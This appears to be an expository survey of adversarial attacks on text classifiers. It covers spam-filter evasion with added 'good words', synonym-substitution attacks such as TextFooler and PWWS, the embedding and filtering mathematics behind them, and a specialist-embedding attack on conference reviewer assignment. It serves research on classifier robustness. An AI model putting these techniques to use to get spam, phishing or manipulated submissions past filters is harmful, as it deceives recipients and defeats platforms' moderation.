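# Synonym substitution and language-model text as adversarial attacks on text classifiers

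## Text classifiers, word embeddings and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Mail providers and online platforms use classifiers to filter more text than their staff could read, so anyone whose text is put in an unwelcome category has a reason to study how the program decides. Researchers have studied two ways of changing the decision. One replaces some words with near-synonyms, and the other leaves the original text unchanged and adds fluent new text that contains chosen words. Either can work because the classifier relies on statistical patterns of word use, which can change a good deal without changing what the text means to a human reader.

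### From words to a label

The simplest classifiers count words. A naive Bayes spam filter, one of two kinds that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked in 2005, gives every word a weight:

weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

Words more common in spam get positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, regardless of their order, adds a constant for how common spam is overall, and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as occurring independently of one another within each category.

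Suppose, using invented figures, that "prize" occurs in 8 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail, that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that the filter blocks scores above zero. A message whose only informative word is "prize" scores log 8, or about 2.08, so the filter blocks it. An attacker can get the message through by adding "Thursday" and "invoice", each found in 1 percent of spam and 4 percent of legitimate mail. Each added word contributes about −1.39, which lowers the total to −0.69. The attacker could instead replace "prize" with "award", found in 2 percent of spam and 3 percent of legitimate mail, for a total of −0.41.

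A neural text classifier represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It looks up these vectors in a table called a word embedding, which is learned from the words that occur near each word, so words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. GloVe, an embedding used often in this literature, commonly has 300 numbers per word. The classifier combines the vectors through layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for each category, and the most probable category becomes the label. With two categories, this is the one whose probability is above one half.

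The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In a simplified example with two-number vectors, "terrible" is at (3, 4), "horrific" at (4, 3) and "Thursday" at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. For "terrible" and "horrific", the product u · v is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. For "terrible" and "Thursday", the product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. Words with high similarity are not always synonyms, because words such as "fast" and "slow" also appear in similar contexts.

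Language models use context, unlike a fixed table of word vectors. An ordinary language model predicts the next word from the words before it, and can write text by repeating this step. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. An attacker can hide one word of a review and take the model's most probable guesses as the candidate set, the words the attack may substitute for it. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that these guesses fit the surrounding text better than neighbours in an embedding do. However, they may change the meaning, since "dull" and "delightful" fit the same gap in most film reviews.

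### What makes a text adversarial

The victim classifier is the model under attack. An adversarial example is an altered text that the victim classifier mislabels, even though the alteration did not change the text's correct label. A hostile review rewritten to be friendly is not an adversarial example if the classifier labels it friendly, because that label is now correct.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) states this in a general form. An attack that changes a text x into x′ succeeds against a model F when a goal function G(F, x′) and all the constraints C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are true. The constraints concern meaning, grammar, the overlap of characters between the two texts, and whether a reader would suspect a change. Which constraints apply depends on the task, and a change that preserves meaning can still change the correct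 label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" can do this when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

The idea of adversarial examples came from image recognition, where they are easier to define. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by shifting the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see. In text, by contrast, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that every change is perceptible, and that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning.

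Image attacks are also hard to apply to text for a mathematical reason. They use the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each input value to raise the classifier's error. Pixel values can move in tiny steps, but if the attacker moves the vector of "terrible" slightly in the useful direction, the result is almost certainly not the vector of any word. The attacker has to switch to an existing word, and existing words seldom lie exactly where the gradient points. An adversarial text is therefore expected to differ from the original only in ways that do not matter, rather than to be indistinguishable from it, and most of the disagreements in this field are about which differences matter.

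### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker is after

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The level of access varies among black-box attacks, which makes a large practical difference.

With score-based access, the attacker submits a text and gets back the label and the classifier's confidence in it. If a substitution lowers that confidence from 90 to 70 percent, the attacker knows it helped, even though the label didn't change. With label-only access, the attacker can't tell whether a substitution helped until the label changes. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) handles this by first replacing many words at random until the label changes, then restoring original words as long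 as the label stays wrong. A real platform may return even less than a label, or may block an account that submits thousands of near-identical texts. Attackers can then train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim classifier and look for texts that fool the surrogate, since these may also fool the victim. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack that sends the victim no queries.

Attacks also differ in whether they aim for one particular wrong label (targeted) or accept any wrong label (untargeted). The two are the same when there are only two categories, because only one label is wrong. The distinction matters when there are more categories, since an attacker who wants a message to reach a specific department gains nothing if the classifier sends it to a different wrong one.

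Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attacked texts on which the attacker achieves their goal, and a perturbation rate, the share of a text's words that the attacker changed. Researchers usually attack only texts that the classifier already labelled correctly. A success rate of 97 percent against a classifier with 90 percent accuracy would therefore leave the classifier right on about 2.7 percent of all texts (3 percent of 90 percent). An attacker allowed to change more words will succeed more often, so a higher success rate can come with a higher perturbation rate.

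### From spam to neural networks

Spammers were changing their wording to evade text classifiers before researchers had a name for the practice. In August 2003 the programmer Paul Graham, whose essays had popularised Bayesian spam filtering, reviewed their methods in *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003). He thought spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones, and that adding good words would be hard. The most useful good words are those especially frequent in a given person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends and terms from their work, and Graham had argued in a December 2002 essay that spammers had no means of finding those out. The argument is weaker where the recipients share a profession with a public literature, because an attacker can collect the terms from its papers.

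John Graham-Cumming, of the mail filter project POPFile, tested whether added words could get spam past a Bayesian filter and presented his results at a conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), his later account, reports that when he added random words to a short spam message, 0.04 percent of the altered messages were delivered. He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a remote image in each message to show whether it had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the outcomes. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past the first filter. The attack was hardly practical, and switching off remote images in the mail program was enough to stop it.

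Lowd and Meek measured the same contrast on a larger scale. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A maximum entropy filter also compares a sum of word weights with a threshold, but its weights are fitted directly to separate the two categories. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

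| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with public spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Querying the filter, keeping the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Querying the filter, keeping the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Choosing words from public texts worked far better, and the most effective method was to choose words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. For the attacks with queries, Lowd and Meek needed only the filter's labels. They first constructed a message that the filter barely classed as spam, then added dictionary words to it one at a time. A word counted as good if adding it made the filter class the message as legitimate.

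Accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to robustness. The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes when there was no attack, but an attacker who could query the filters needed fewer words to get spam past it, because it gave some words very large weights. In a separate test, query-based attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63 and almost 100 percent. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on attacked messages, this loss almost disappeared. That result assumes that the defender retrains faster than the attacker finds new words.

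Lowd and Meek also considered whether a filter could look for lists of unrelated words. They doubted this would work, since an attacker could search the internet for paragraphs rich in the good words or use a language model to build sentences around them. In present terms, the good words are required words, which generated text must contain to shift the classifier's output.

Word substitution against neural classifiers followed about a decade later. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier with full access to its weights. For each word, they computed the direction in which its vector should move, then picked the word closest to that direction from a dictionary of 10,000. Changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words, a perturbation rate near 13 percent, made the classifier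 mislabel all 2,000 reviews. However, the classifier had been trained on these same reviews, and the procedure included no step to preserve meaning or grammar. One altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" replacing "I".

Alzantot and colleagues based their attack on synonyms. It needed access only to the classifier's confidence scores. It chose replacements from neighbouring words in an embedding that had been adjusted to bring synonyms together, and used a language model to discard words that did not fit the context. Against a film-review classifier, it succeeded 97 percent of the time, changing an average of 14.7 percent of words with a limit of 20 percent. In one review, they moved the classifier from 78 percent confidence in "negative" to 60 percent confidence in "positive", mostly by changing "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying". They asked 20 volunteers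 to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3 percent of the answers matched the original label.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) still take replacement words from GloVe in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. The targeted models have changed more than the method. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, general-purpose language models that its experiments use as classifiers.

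### Five premises

To say that someone can defeat a text classifier by changing or adding words is to make several claims at once, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. Five things have to be true of the same text:

1. The replacement or the added text leaves the correct label unchanged.
2. The classifier's output changes.
3. The attacker can find the change with the access available.
4. A reader finds the result plausible.
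5. No detector flags it.

A practical attack needs all five. The altered review from Papernot and colleagues has only some of them. It is still plainly negative and the classifier got it wrong, but no reader would take it for ordinary English.

Many studies test only whether the output changes and whether a given level of access is enough to find the change. Both are easy to measure because a computer can count the flipped labels. Testing the rest requires people or a detector. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, found that few of the works it covered had considered whether the correct output stayed the same. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) list 15 attack papers. Three used no human judges, and six asked judges about the label or meaning but not about whether the text seemed natural.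 The other six covered both, five of them with fewer than ten participants. Other studies use automatic scores instead of human judges. *Q-FAKER*, for instance, rates its texts by sentence similarity, predictability under a language model and added grammatical errors.

The five trade off against each other, so they shouldn't be multiplied together as if they were independent, and an attack that does well on one may not do well on the others. When Morris and colleagues tightened a well-known synonym attack's limits on meaning and grammar until human judges were more satisfied, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. The original figure correctly measured how often the output changed, but gave little indication of how often this happened when the text kept its meaning.

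How much plausibility matters depends on who reads the text. Morris and colleagues mention that people who download an illegally shared PDF know that somebody has altered it to get it past a filter, and do not mind. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) questions whether security research should require changes to be unnoticeable. A phishing email, however, has to convince its recipient after it passes the filter.

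Each word replaced by a synonym could change the text's correct label, because a near-synonym may differ too much in meaning. Adding text usually doesn't change the label. For example, a spam message with an added paragraph about gardening is still spam, though a reader may notice that the paragraph is out of place.

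## When two words count as synonyms

A program that swaps words for synonyms needs a rule for which words qualify. The right synonym for "cheap" depends on the sentence. Most attack programs look the word up in a dictionary or a table of word vectors, or use a language model to suggest replacements. These methods test different relations between words, but attack papers tend to call all of them synonymy.

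### Four relations under one name

Two words can count as synonyms because they share a dictionary meaning, mean the same thing in a particular sentence, occur in similar contexts, or can be exchanged without changing a text's correct label. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, show that words can meet the first criterion but not the second, using the sentence "I highly recommend it" from a film review. They look up "recommend" in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one for each sense. "Commend" appears under the sense of expressing a good opinion, while "urge" and "advocate" appear under the sense of pushing for something. All three are synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" keeps the meaning of the review.

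"Cheap" and "inexpensive" are interchangeable in "a cheap hotel" but not in "a cheap joke". Swapping them can change a film review's correct label, because a reviewer who calls the effects cheap is usually complaining, while one who calls them inexpensive may be praising the director's thrift.

"Good" and "bad" are opposites that fit almost all the same contexts. Swapping them usually reverses the correct label of a film review, but usually doesn't change that of a news story sorted by topic, because a report on a company's bad year is still business news. Whether the swap in the news story counts as legitimate depends on the definition. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the two texts be close together and that an oracle that always knows the correct label give both the same one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin,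 Jin and colleagues, 2019) also requires the altered text to have the same meaning as the original. Morris and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

A hypernym is a word for a broader class, as "dog" is for "spaniel". Replacing "spaniel" with "dog" drops a detail but leaves a true sentence true, while replacing "dog" with "spaniel" adds a claim the writer never made. Neither change matters much to a sentiment classifier, but the direction matters a great deal in textual entailment, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "she walked a spaniel" implies "she walked a dog", but not the reverse. The distance between two word vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017)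 therefore keeps directed hypernym pairs separate from its roughly one million synonym pairs and 381,000 antonym pairs when it adjusts an embedding.

### Why opposites end up close together

Skip-gram, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a standard way to train a word embedding. The program moves through a large collection of text one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours, for example the five words on either side. It keeps two vectors for every word: v for when the word is at the centre, and u for when it is a neighbour. All of them start out random. In the common version, called negative sampling, the program also pairs the centre word with a few words drawn at random, and learns to tell the real pairs from the random ones. It estimates the probability that a pair of centre word w and neighbour c is real as

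σ(u_c · v_w), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and for each real pair it adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σₙ log σ(−uₙ · v_w)

where n runs over the random words. The resulting change to the centre word's vector is

v_w ← v_w + η [ (1 − σ(u_c · v_w)) u_c − Σₙ σ(uₙ · v_w) uₙ ]

where η is a small step size. If η is 0.1 and all the products are still zero, every σ equals 0.5, so the step adds 0.05 times the real neighbour's vector and subtracts 0.05 times the vector of each random word. After many such steps, the position of v_w depends mainly on which neighbours the word has had.

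"Expensive" and "inexpensive" both occur next to "restaurant", "hotel" and "very", so the procedure pushes their vectors in similar directions. Nothing in the training data shows that the two words exclude each other. The same thing happens with GloVe, which uses counts of how often words occur together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" as "west".

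### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues proposed correcting a trained word embedding by moving its vectors to agree with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The method measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then adjusts each word's original vector v to a new vector v′ by minimising the sum of three loss terms.

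The antonym cost pushes opposites apart until they are at right angles:

AR = Σ max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′_w)), over all listed antonym pairs (u, w)

The synonym cost pulls synonyms together:

SA = Σ d(v′ᵤ, v′_w), over all listed synonym pairs (u, w)

The preservation cost keeps the original neighbourhoods from breaking up:

VSP = Σ max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)), over all words i and their original close neighbours j

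Two antonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are at distance 0.2, so they add 0.8 to the antonym loss. Two synonyms with a similarity of 0.6 add 0.4 to the synonym loss. If the adjustment increases the distance between a word and its neighbour from 0.1 to 0.3, the pair adds 0.2 to the preservation loss, but a pair that has moved closer adds nothing. The first two losses move only listed words, while the preservation loss tends to make their neighbours move with them.

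Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms of the objective function equal weight and used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning, the correction raised the correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human one from 0.41 to 0.58. In another embedding, it fixed eight of the 17 pairs with the largest errors, and five of those eight were in neither the synonym list nor the antonym list.

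After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "overpriced" implies criticism and "afford" is a verb. The neighbours of "British" still include "London" and "BBC". Counter-fitting can only separate words that its lists identify as different, either directly or through their effects on nearby words, and many associated words are neither synonyms nor antonyms. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a later method, Attract-Repel, which moves a listed pair only when some other word is in the wrong position relative to it. Attack papers have nevertheless mostly continued to use counter-fitted GloVe.

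### From an embedding to a candidate set

The usual definition of a candidate set takes the k words nearest to the original in the counter-fitted embedding, and drops any that are farther away than a distance δ. Wang and colleagues write it as

Syn(w, δ, k) = the k nearest words ŵ for which ‖w − ŵ‖ < δ

where ‖w − ŵ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors. They set k to 10 and δ to 0.5. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, use 8 and 0.5. Both limits are needed. With only k, a word that has no synonyms would still get ten candidates, and with only δ, a word in a crowded part of the embedding could get dozens. Wang and colleagues found that values set too low leave out real synonyms, and values set too high let in words that aren't close in meaning.

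TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, uses much looser settings, which Morris and colleagues later tightened. It takes the 50 nearest words as candidates and requires a minimum cosine similarity, which Jin and colleagues give as 0.7 and later studies of the attack give as 0.5. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, and a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1. TextFooler then discards candidates whose part of speech differs from the original word's. It also compares the sentence before and after each swap using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector, and rejects swaps that change this vector too much.

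### Dictionaries and masked language models

A dictionary avoids the problem of opposites because its editors have already separated synonyms from antonyms. PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes its candidates from WordNet without further filtering. It pools synonyms from all of a word's senses without checking which sense the sentence uses, so "urge" becomes a candidate for "recommend" in the film review.

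Sememe dictionaries break meanings into minimal units called sememes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) describes the best-known one, HowNet, which labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. An attack can treat two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Like WordNet, HowNet treats each sense of a word separately, so an attack that ignores the sentence can still choose a substitute for the wrong sense.

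Masked language models do take the sentence into account. Most attacks use BERT, which Google released in 2018. An attack can hide a word and take BERT's guesses, or leave the word visible and collect the words that BERT ranks highest for that position. BERT-Attack and BAE both use BERT and consider about 50 suggestions per word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting texts as fluent and faithful to the original meaning. BERT is trained to predict words that fit, but a word can fit the gap and still reverse the meaning, as with "dull" and "delightful".

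In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers 100 word replacements from each of four attacks, each inside a short stretch of text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24 percent of TextFooler's replacements, 13 percent of PWWS's, 7 percent of BERT-Attack's and 3 percent of BAE's. BERT-Attack and BAE, which relied on BERT alone to suggest words, did worst, even though BAE required a higher sentence similarity than any of the others.

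People can also mistake words that fit the same context for words that mean the same thing. Hauser and colleagues included "good" and "bad" as a test pair that they expected workers to reject. Many workers accepted it in a trial run, so they had to explain the difference in the instructions. Studies with loosely worded questions about whether two texts are similar may therefore overstate how much meaning an attack preserves.

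Most attacks change several words, so errors also accumulate. If 24 percent of single replacements are acceptable and each is independent of the rest, both replacements in a two-word change are acceptable about 6 percent of the time. Hauser and colleagues applied this calculation to the number of words each attack changed, and estimated that about 4 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1 percent of BAE's consisted entirely of acceptable replacements. Replacements in one text are not independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that assuming independence makes the estimates too high, because several small shifts in one sentence are more noticeable than one.

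### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet instead of human raters to check the word replacements in adversarial examples that other researchers had generated. The examples mainly targeted a version of BERT trained to sort news stories into four topics. Chiang and Lee used software to guess which sense each original word had in its sentence, then sorted the replacements into synonyms for that sense, synonyms for another sense, different forms of the same word (such as "recommends" for "recommend"), antonyms, and everything else. They regard only the first group as valid. They reject different forms of the same word because the change usually makes the sentence ungrammatical.

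| Attack on the news classifier | Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Form of same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted GloVe | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | BERT | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler with stricter filters | Counter-fitted GloVe | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

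On this count, 84 percent of PWWS's replacements are invalid, as are about 99 percent of TextFooler's and BAE's. Antonyms make up the remaining 0.3 percent for BAE. Chiang and Lee also give a slightly different breakdown of the same 26,600 PWWS replacements, in which 20.2 percent use the right sense of the original word and 75.4 percent use another. In one PWWS example, a scientist's analysis of a politician's blood becomes an analysis of "his lineage".

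They also examined the candidates before any filtering, collecting 30 from each of three sources for each word that TextFooler had changed. The counter-fitted embedding supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, or roughly one for every five words. BERT supplied 0.14 when it could see the original word and 0.08 when the word was hidden. More than 27 of the 30 candidates had no relation to the original word recorded in WordNet. The candidates for "team" in a story about a private space race included "squad" from the embedding, but also "appliance" and "computer". With the word hidden, BERT's suggestions included "helicopter" and "charity".

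The two studies differ on which attack is better. By Chiang and Lee's count, PWWS uses real synonyms about 20 times as often as TextFooler, but crowd workers who saw the replacements in context preferred TextFooler's. They accepted about a quarter of TextFooler's replacements, far more than the 0.8 percent confirmed using WordNet, and word forms account for only a small part of the gap. Chiang and Lee treat a WordNet listing as a minimum requirement for a valid replacement, but people evidently accept words that WordNet doesn't list. The split between right and wrong senses also depends on software that can guess the sense incorrectly. The 99 percent figure is therefore probably too high for TextFooler, though three-quarters of its replacements still received human ratings below "somewhat agree".

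Neither study measured whether the correct label had changed. The story about the politician's "lineage" is still world news. A text with several of these bad replacements could still be an adversarial example under the definition by Wang and colleagues, and most of the volunteers whom Alzantot and colleagues asked to label altered film reviews gave the original label. Keeping the correct label is enough for a claim about how fragile a classifier is, but it does little for an attacker whose readers have to understand the message.

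### Why the filters let them through

The filters in these attacks measure how similar two words or sentences are, and Chiang and Lee tested whether valid replacements score higher than invalid ones. For word similarity, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups (1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing). Word similarity separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, at 0.980, as expected after counter-fitting. It was much worse at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms, at 0.627. The embedding has a single vector for "recommend", which covers every sense of the word and, in a general embedding, every field in which people use it.

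The score for distinguishing synonyms from other forms of the same word was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. "Recommends" is typically closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is, so raising the minimum similarity removes synonyms before it removes ungrammatical word forms.

The sentence filter fails because changing one word barely changes a sentence's vector. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in the news texts and measured the similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words generally left the similarity above 0.80, and attacks often set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower. A newer and stronger encoder gave much the same result. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because most encoders are not trained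 to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Hauser and colleagues found another flaw in TextFooler's similarity check. After each swap, it compared the new text with the version just before that swap, not with the original, so the text could pass every check while moving steadily further from the original. When they compared every version with the original and kept essentially the same minimum similarities, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85 to 25 percent on news stories and from 90 to 49 percent on Yelp reviews.

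Grammar checkers miss many of the errors that word swaps cause. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text. It found nothing wrong with "IBM to hires even more new workers". TextFooler's part-of-speech filter is no substitute, because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

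### What stricter filters cost

An attack's designer could argue that bad replacements show only that the filters were too loose. Morris and colleagues tested tighter filters in 2020, before Chiang and Lee's count. Using human ratings to choose the limits, they raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity to 0.9 and its minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added LanguageTool. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges' agreement that the meaning was preserved rose from 3.41 to 4.06 for long film reviews and from 3.05 to 3.94 for Yelp reviews. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0 to 13.9 percent on the film reviews and from 93.2 to 5.3 percent on Yelp.

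Most of that loss came from the word filter. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two, success on Yelp went back up to 74.6 percent. Removing only the sentence filter brought it to 22.9 percent, and removing only the grammar checker to 5.8 percent. Hauser and colleagues raised the limits in smaller steps, always comparing with the original text, and obtained these success rates against BERT:

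| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | News stories | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The other attacks' success rates fall even more when substitutes must meet a minimum word similarity. Hauser and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5, the lowest setting in the table. On news stories, PWWS's success rate fell from 65 to 16 percent, BERT-Attack's from 79 to 21 percent and BAE's from 14 to 0.3 percent. Few of BERT's suggestions are close to the original word in the embedding, so the filter leaves few substitutes for the attacks that rely on them.

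The stricter filters preserve meaning better than they preserve grammar. Morris and colleagues reported that none of the filtered texts contained a new grammatical error, but they checked with LanguageTool, which misses most wrong verb forms. In Chiang and Lee's count for the filtered attack, in the last row of their results above, 43 percent of the replacements are other forms of the original word, and only 4 percent are synonyms in the right sense. In one example, the filtered attack turned "Recall Vote" into "Recall Voted". Judges may reasonably agree that such a change keeps the meaning, and the classifier's mistake is real, but it shows a weakness to bad grammar rather than to synonyms.

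High similarity limits also reject good replacements. Hauser and colleagues object that the limits chosen by Morris and colleagues exclude many swaps that their own crowd workers had accepted at lower similarity scores. Attacks that preserve meaning could therefore succeed more than 5 or 14 percent of the time, since a better filter could keep some of the synonyms that a high cosine threshold rejects. Chiang and Lee's first suggestion is to identify the sense of a word before looking up its synonyms in WordNet. They did not build an attack that does this, so their study does not establish how often one would succeed.

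## Synonyms learned from specialist corpora

A word's sense is easier to work out when the text comes from a single field. In a security paper, "host" almost always means a computer on a network. A general embedding has only one vector for "host", learned from television listings as well as technical papers, so an attack that relies on the embedding might change "the infected host" to "the infected presenter".

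Researchers have looked for better replacement words in embeddings trained on text from one field, language models adapted to that field, and vocabularies of its terms compiled by experts. The evidence is strongest for the vocabularies, which have been tested in experiments on medical text, although they too supply some odd replacements.

### Where general embeddings go wrong

Attacks that draw on counter-fitted GloVe, such as that of Yang and colleagues, use the same word vectors for film reviews as for clinical notes.

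A word with a field-specific sense can get a different vector from specialist text than from general text. As a simplified example, suppose that words about entertaining, such as "presenter", have the vector (1, 0), that words about computers, such as "machine", have the vector (0, 1), and that a word's vector is the average over its uses. If three-quarters of the uses of "host" in general text concern parties and television and the rest concern computers, its vector is (0.75, 0.25). Its cosine similarity is then 0.95 to "presenter" and 0.32 to "machine", so an attack that requires a similarity of 0.5 would accept "presenter" and reject "machine", even where "host" means a computer. If only a tenth of the uses in security papers concern entertaining, the vector learned from those papers is (0.1, 0.9), and the similarities are 0.11 and 0.99.

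In medical text, a synonym for the wrong sense of a word can reverse a sentence's meaning. "Positive" is close to "encouraging" in ordinary English, but a positive biopsy is usually bad news. Restricting the corpus to one field reduces the number of senses, but some words still have more than one. "Kernel" in a security paper usually means the core of an operating system, but in a paper that uses machine learning to detect malware, it may mean a mathematical function.

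Many technical terms are phrases, while most embeddings store single words. A "buffer overflow" happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. "Cushion" is a fair synonym for "buffer" elsewhere, but nobody writes "cushion overflow". Mikolov and colleagues offered a partial remedy in 2013, which is to join two words into one token before training if they occur together unusually often. They score each pair as

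score(a, b) = (count(a b) − c) / (count(a) × count(b))

where c is a discount that keeps out pairs seen only a few times. Suppose "buffer" occurs 2,000 times in a corpus, "overflow" 1,000 times and "buffer overflow" 500 times. With c at 100, the phrase scores 400/2,000,000, or 0.0002. If "new" occurs 100,000 times and "new buffer" 120 times, that pair scores 0.0000001. A threshold between the two scores gives "buffer overflow" a vector and neighbours of its own, and leaves "new buffer" as two words.

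Rare terms have a different problem, which is too little training data. With a window of five words on either side, each occurrence of a word gives skip-gram at most ten real pairs to learn from. The vector of a term that occurs twice gets only about 20 small adjustments, so it stays near its random starting point and its nearest neighbours are largely accidental. Training software often drops such words, which leaves the attack with no candidates for terms that a specialist classifier may rely on most.

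### An embedding trained on security papers

*No more Reviewer #2*, a 2023 paper by Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, describes an attack on software that assigns conference submissions to reviewers. The software estimates a paper's topics from its word counts, so the attacker wants to raise some counts and lower others. For the attack, Eisenhofer's team used the 2013 method of Mikolov and colleagues to train a specialist embedding on 11,770 papers by 528 researchers who had served on the committees of two large security conferences.

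The attack can add a wanted word by using the embedding to look up synonyms of each word in the submission. If a wanted word is among them, the attack substitutes it for the original. The attack can also delete an unwanted word by replacing it with one of its synonyms from the embedding. In both cases, the attack picks at random from the candidates that have the same part of speech as the original word.

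Every replacement changes two word counts. Suppose a submission contains "host" 12 times and "machine" 3 times, and the attacker wants fewer of the first and more of the second. Changing one "host" to "machine" helps with both, giving counts of 11 and 4. If the attacker only wanted to add "machine", the lower count for "host" would be a side effect. When the attacker replaces a word to remove it, the randomly chosen synonym raises a count that the attacker may have wanted to leave alone. As Eisenhofer and colleagues describe it, the procedure does not search for swaps that serve both purposes. Still, a swap has a side effect on only one other count, whereas a new sentence written to include one wanted word also adds all its other words.

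The assignment software reduces words to their stems before counting them, so "attacker" and "attackable" both count as "attack", and swapping one for the other would not change the counts. This removes any reason to use the ungrammatical word forms that made up much of the stricter TextFooler's output, at least when they share a stem with the words they replace.

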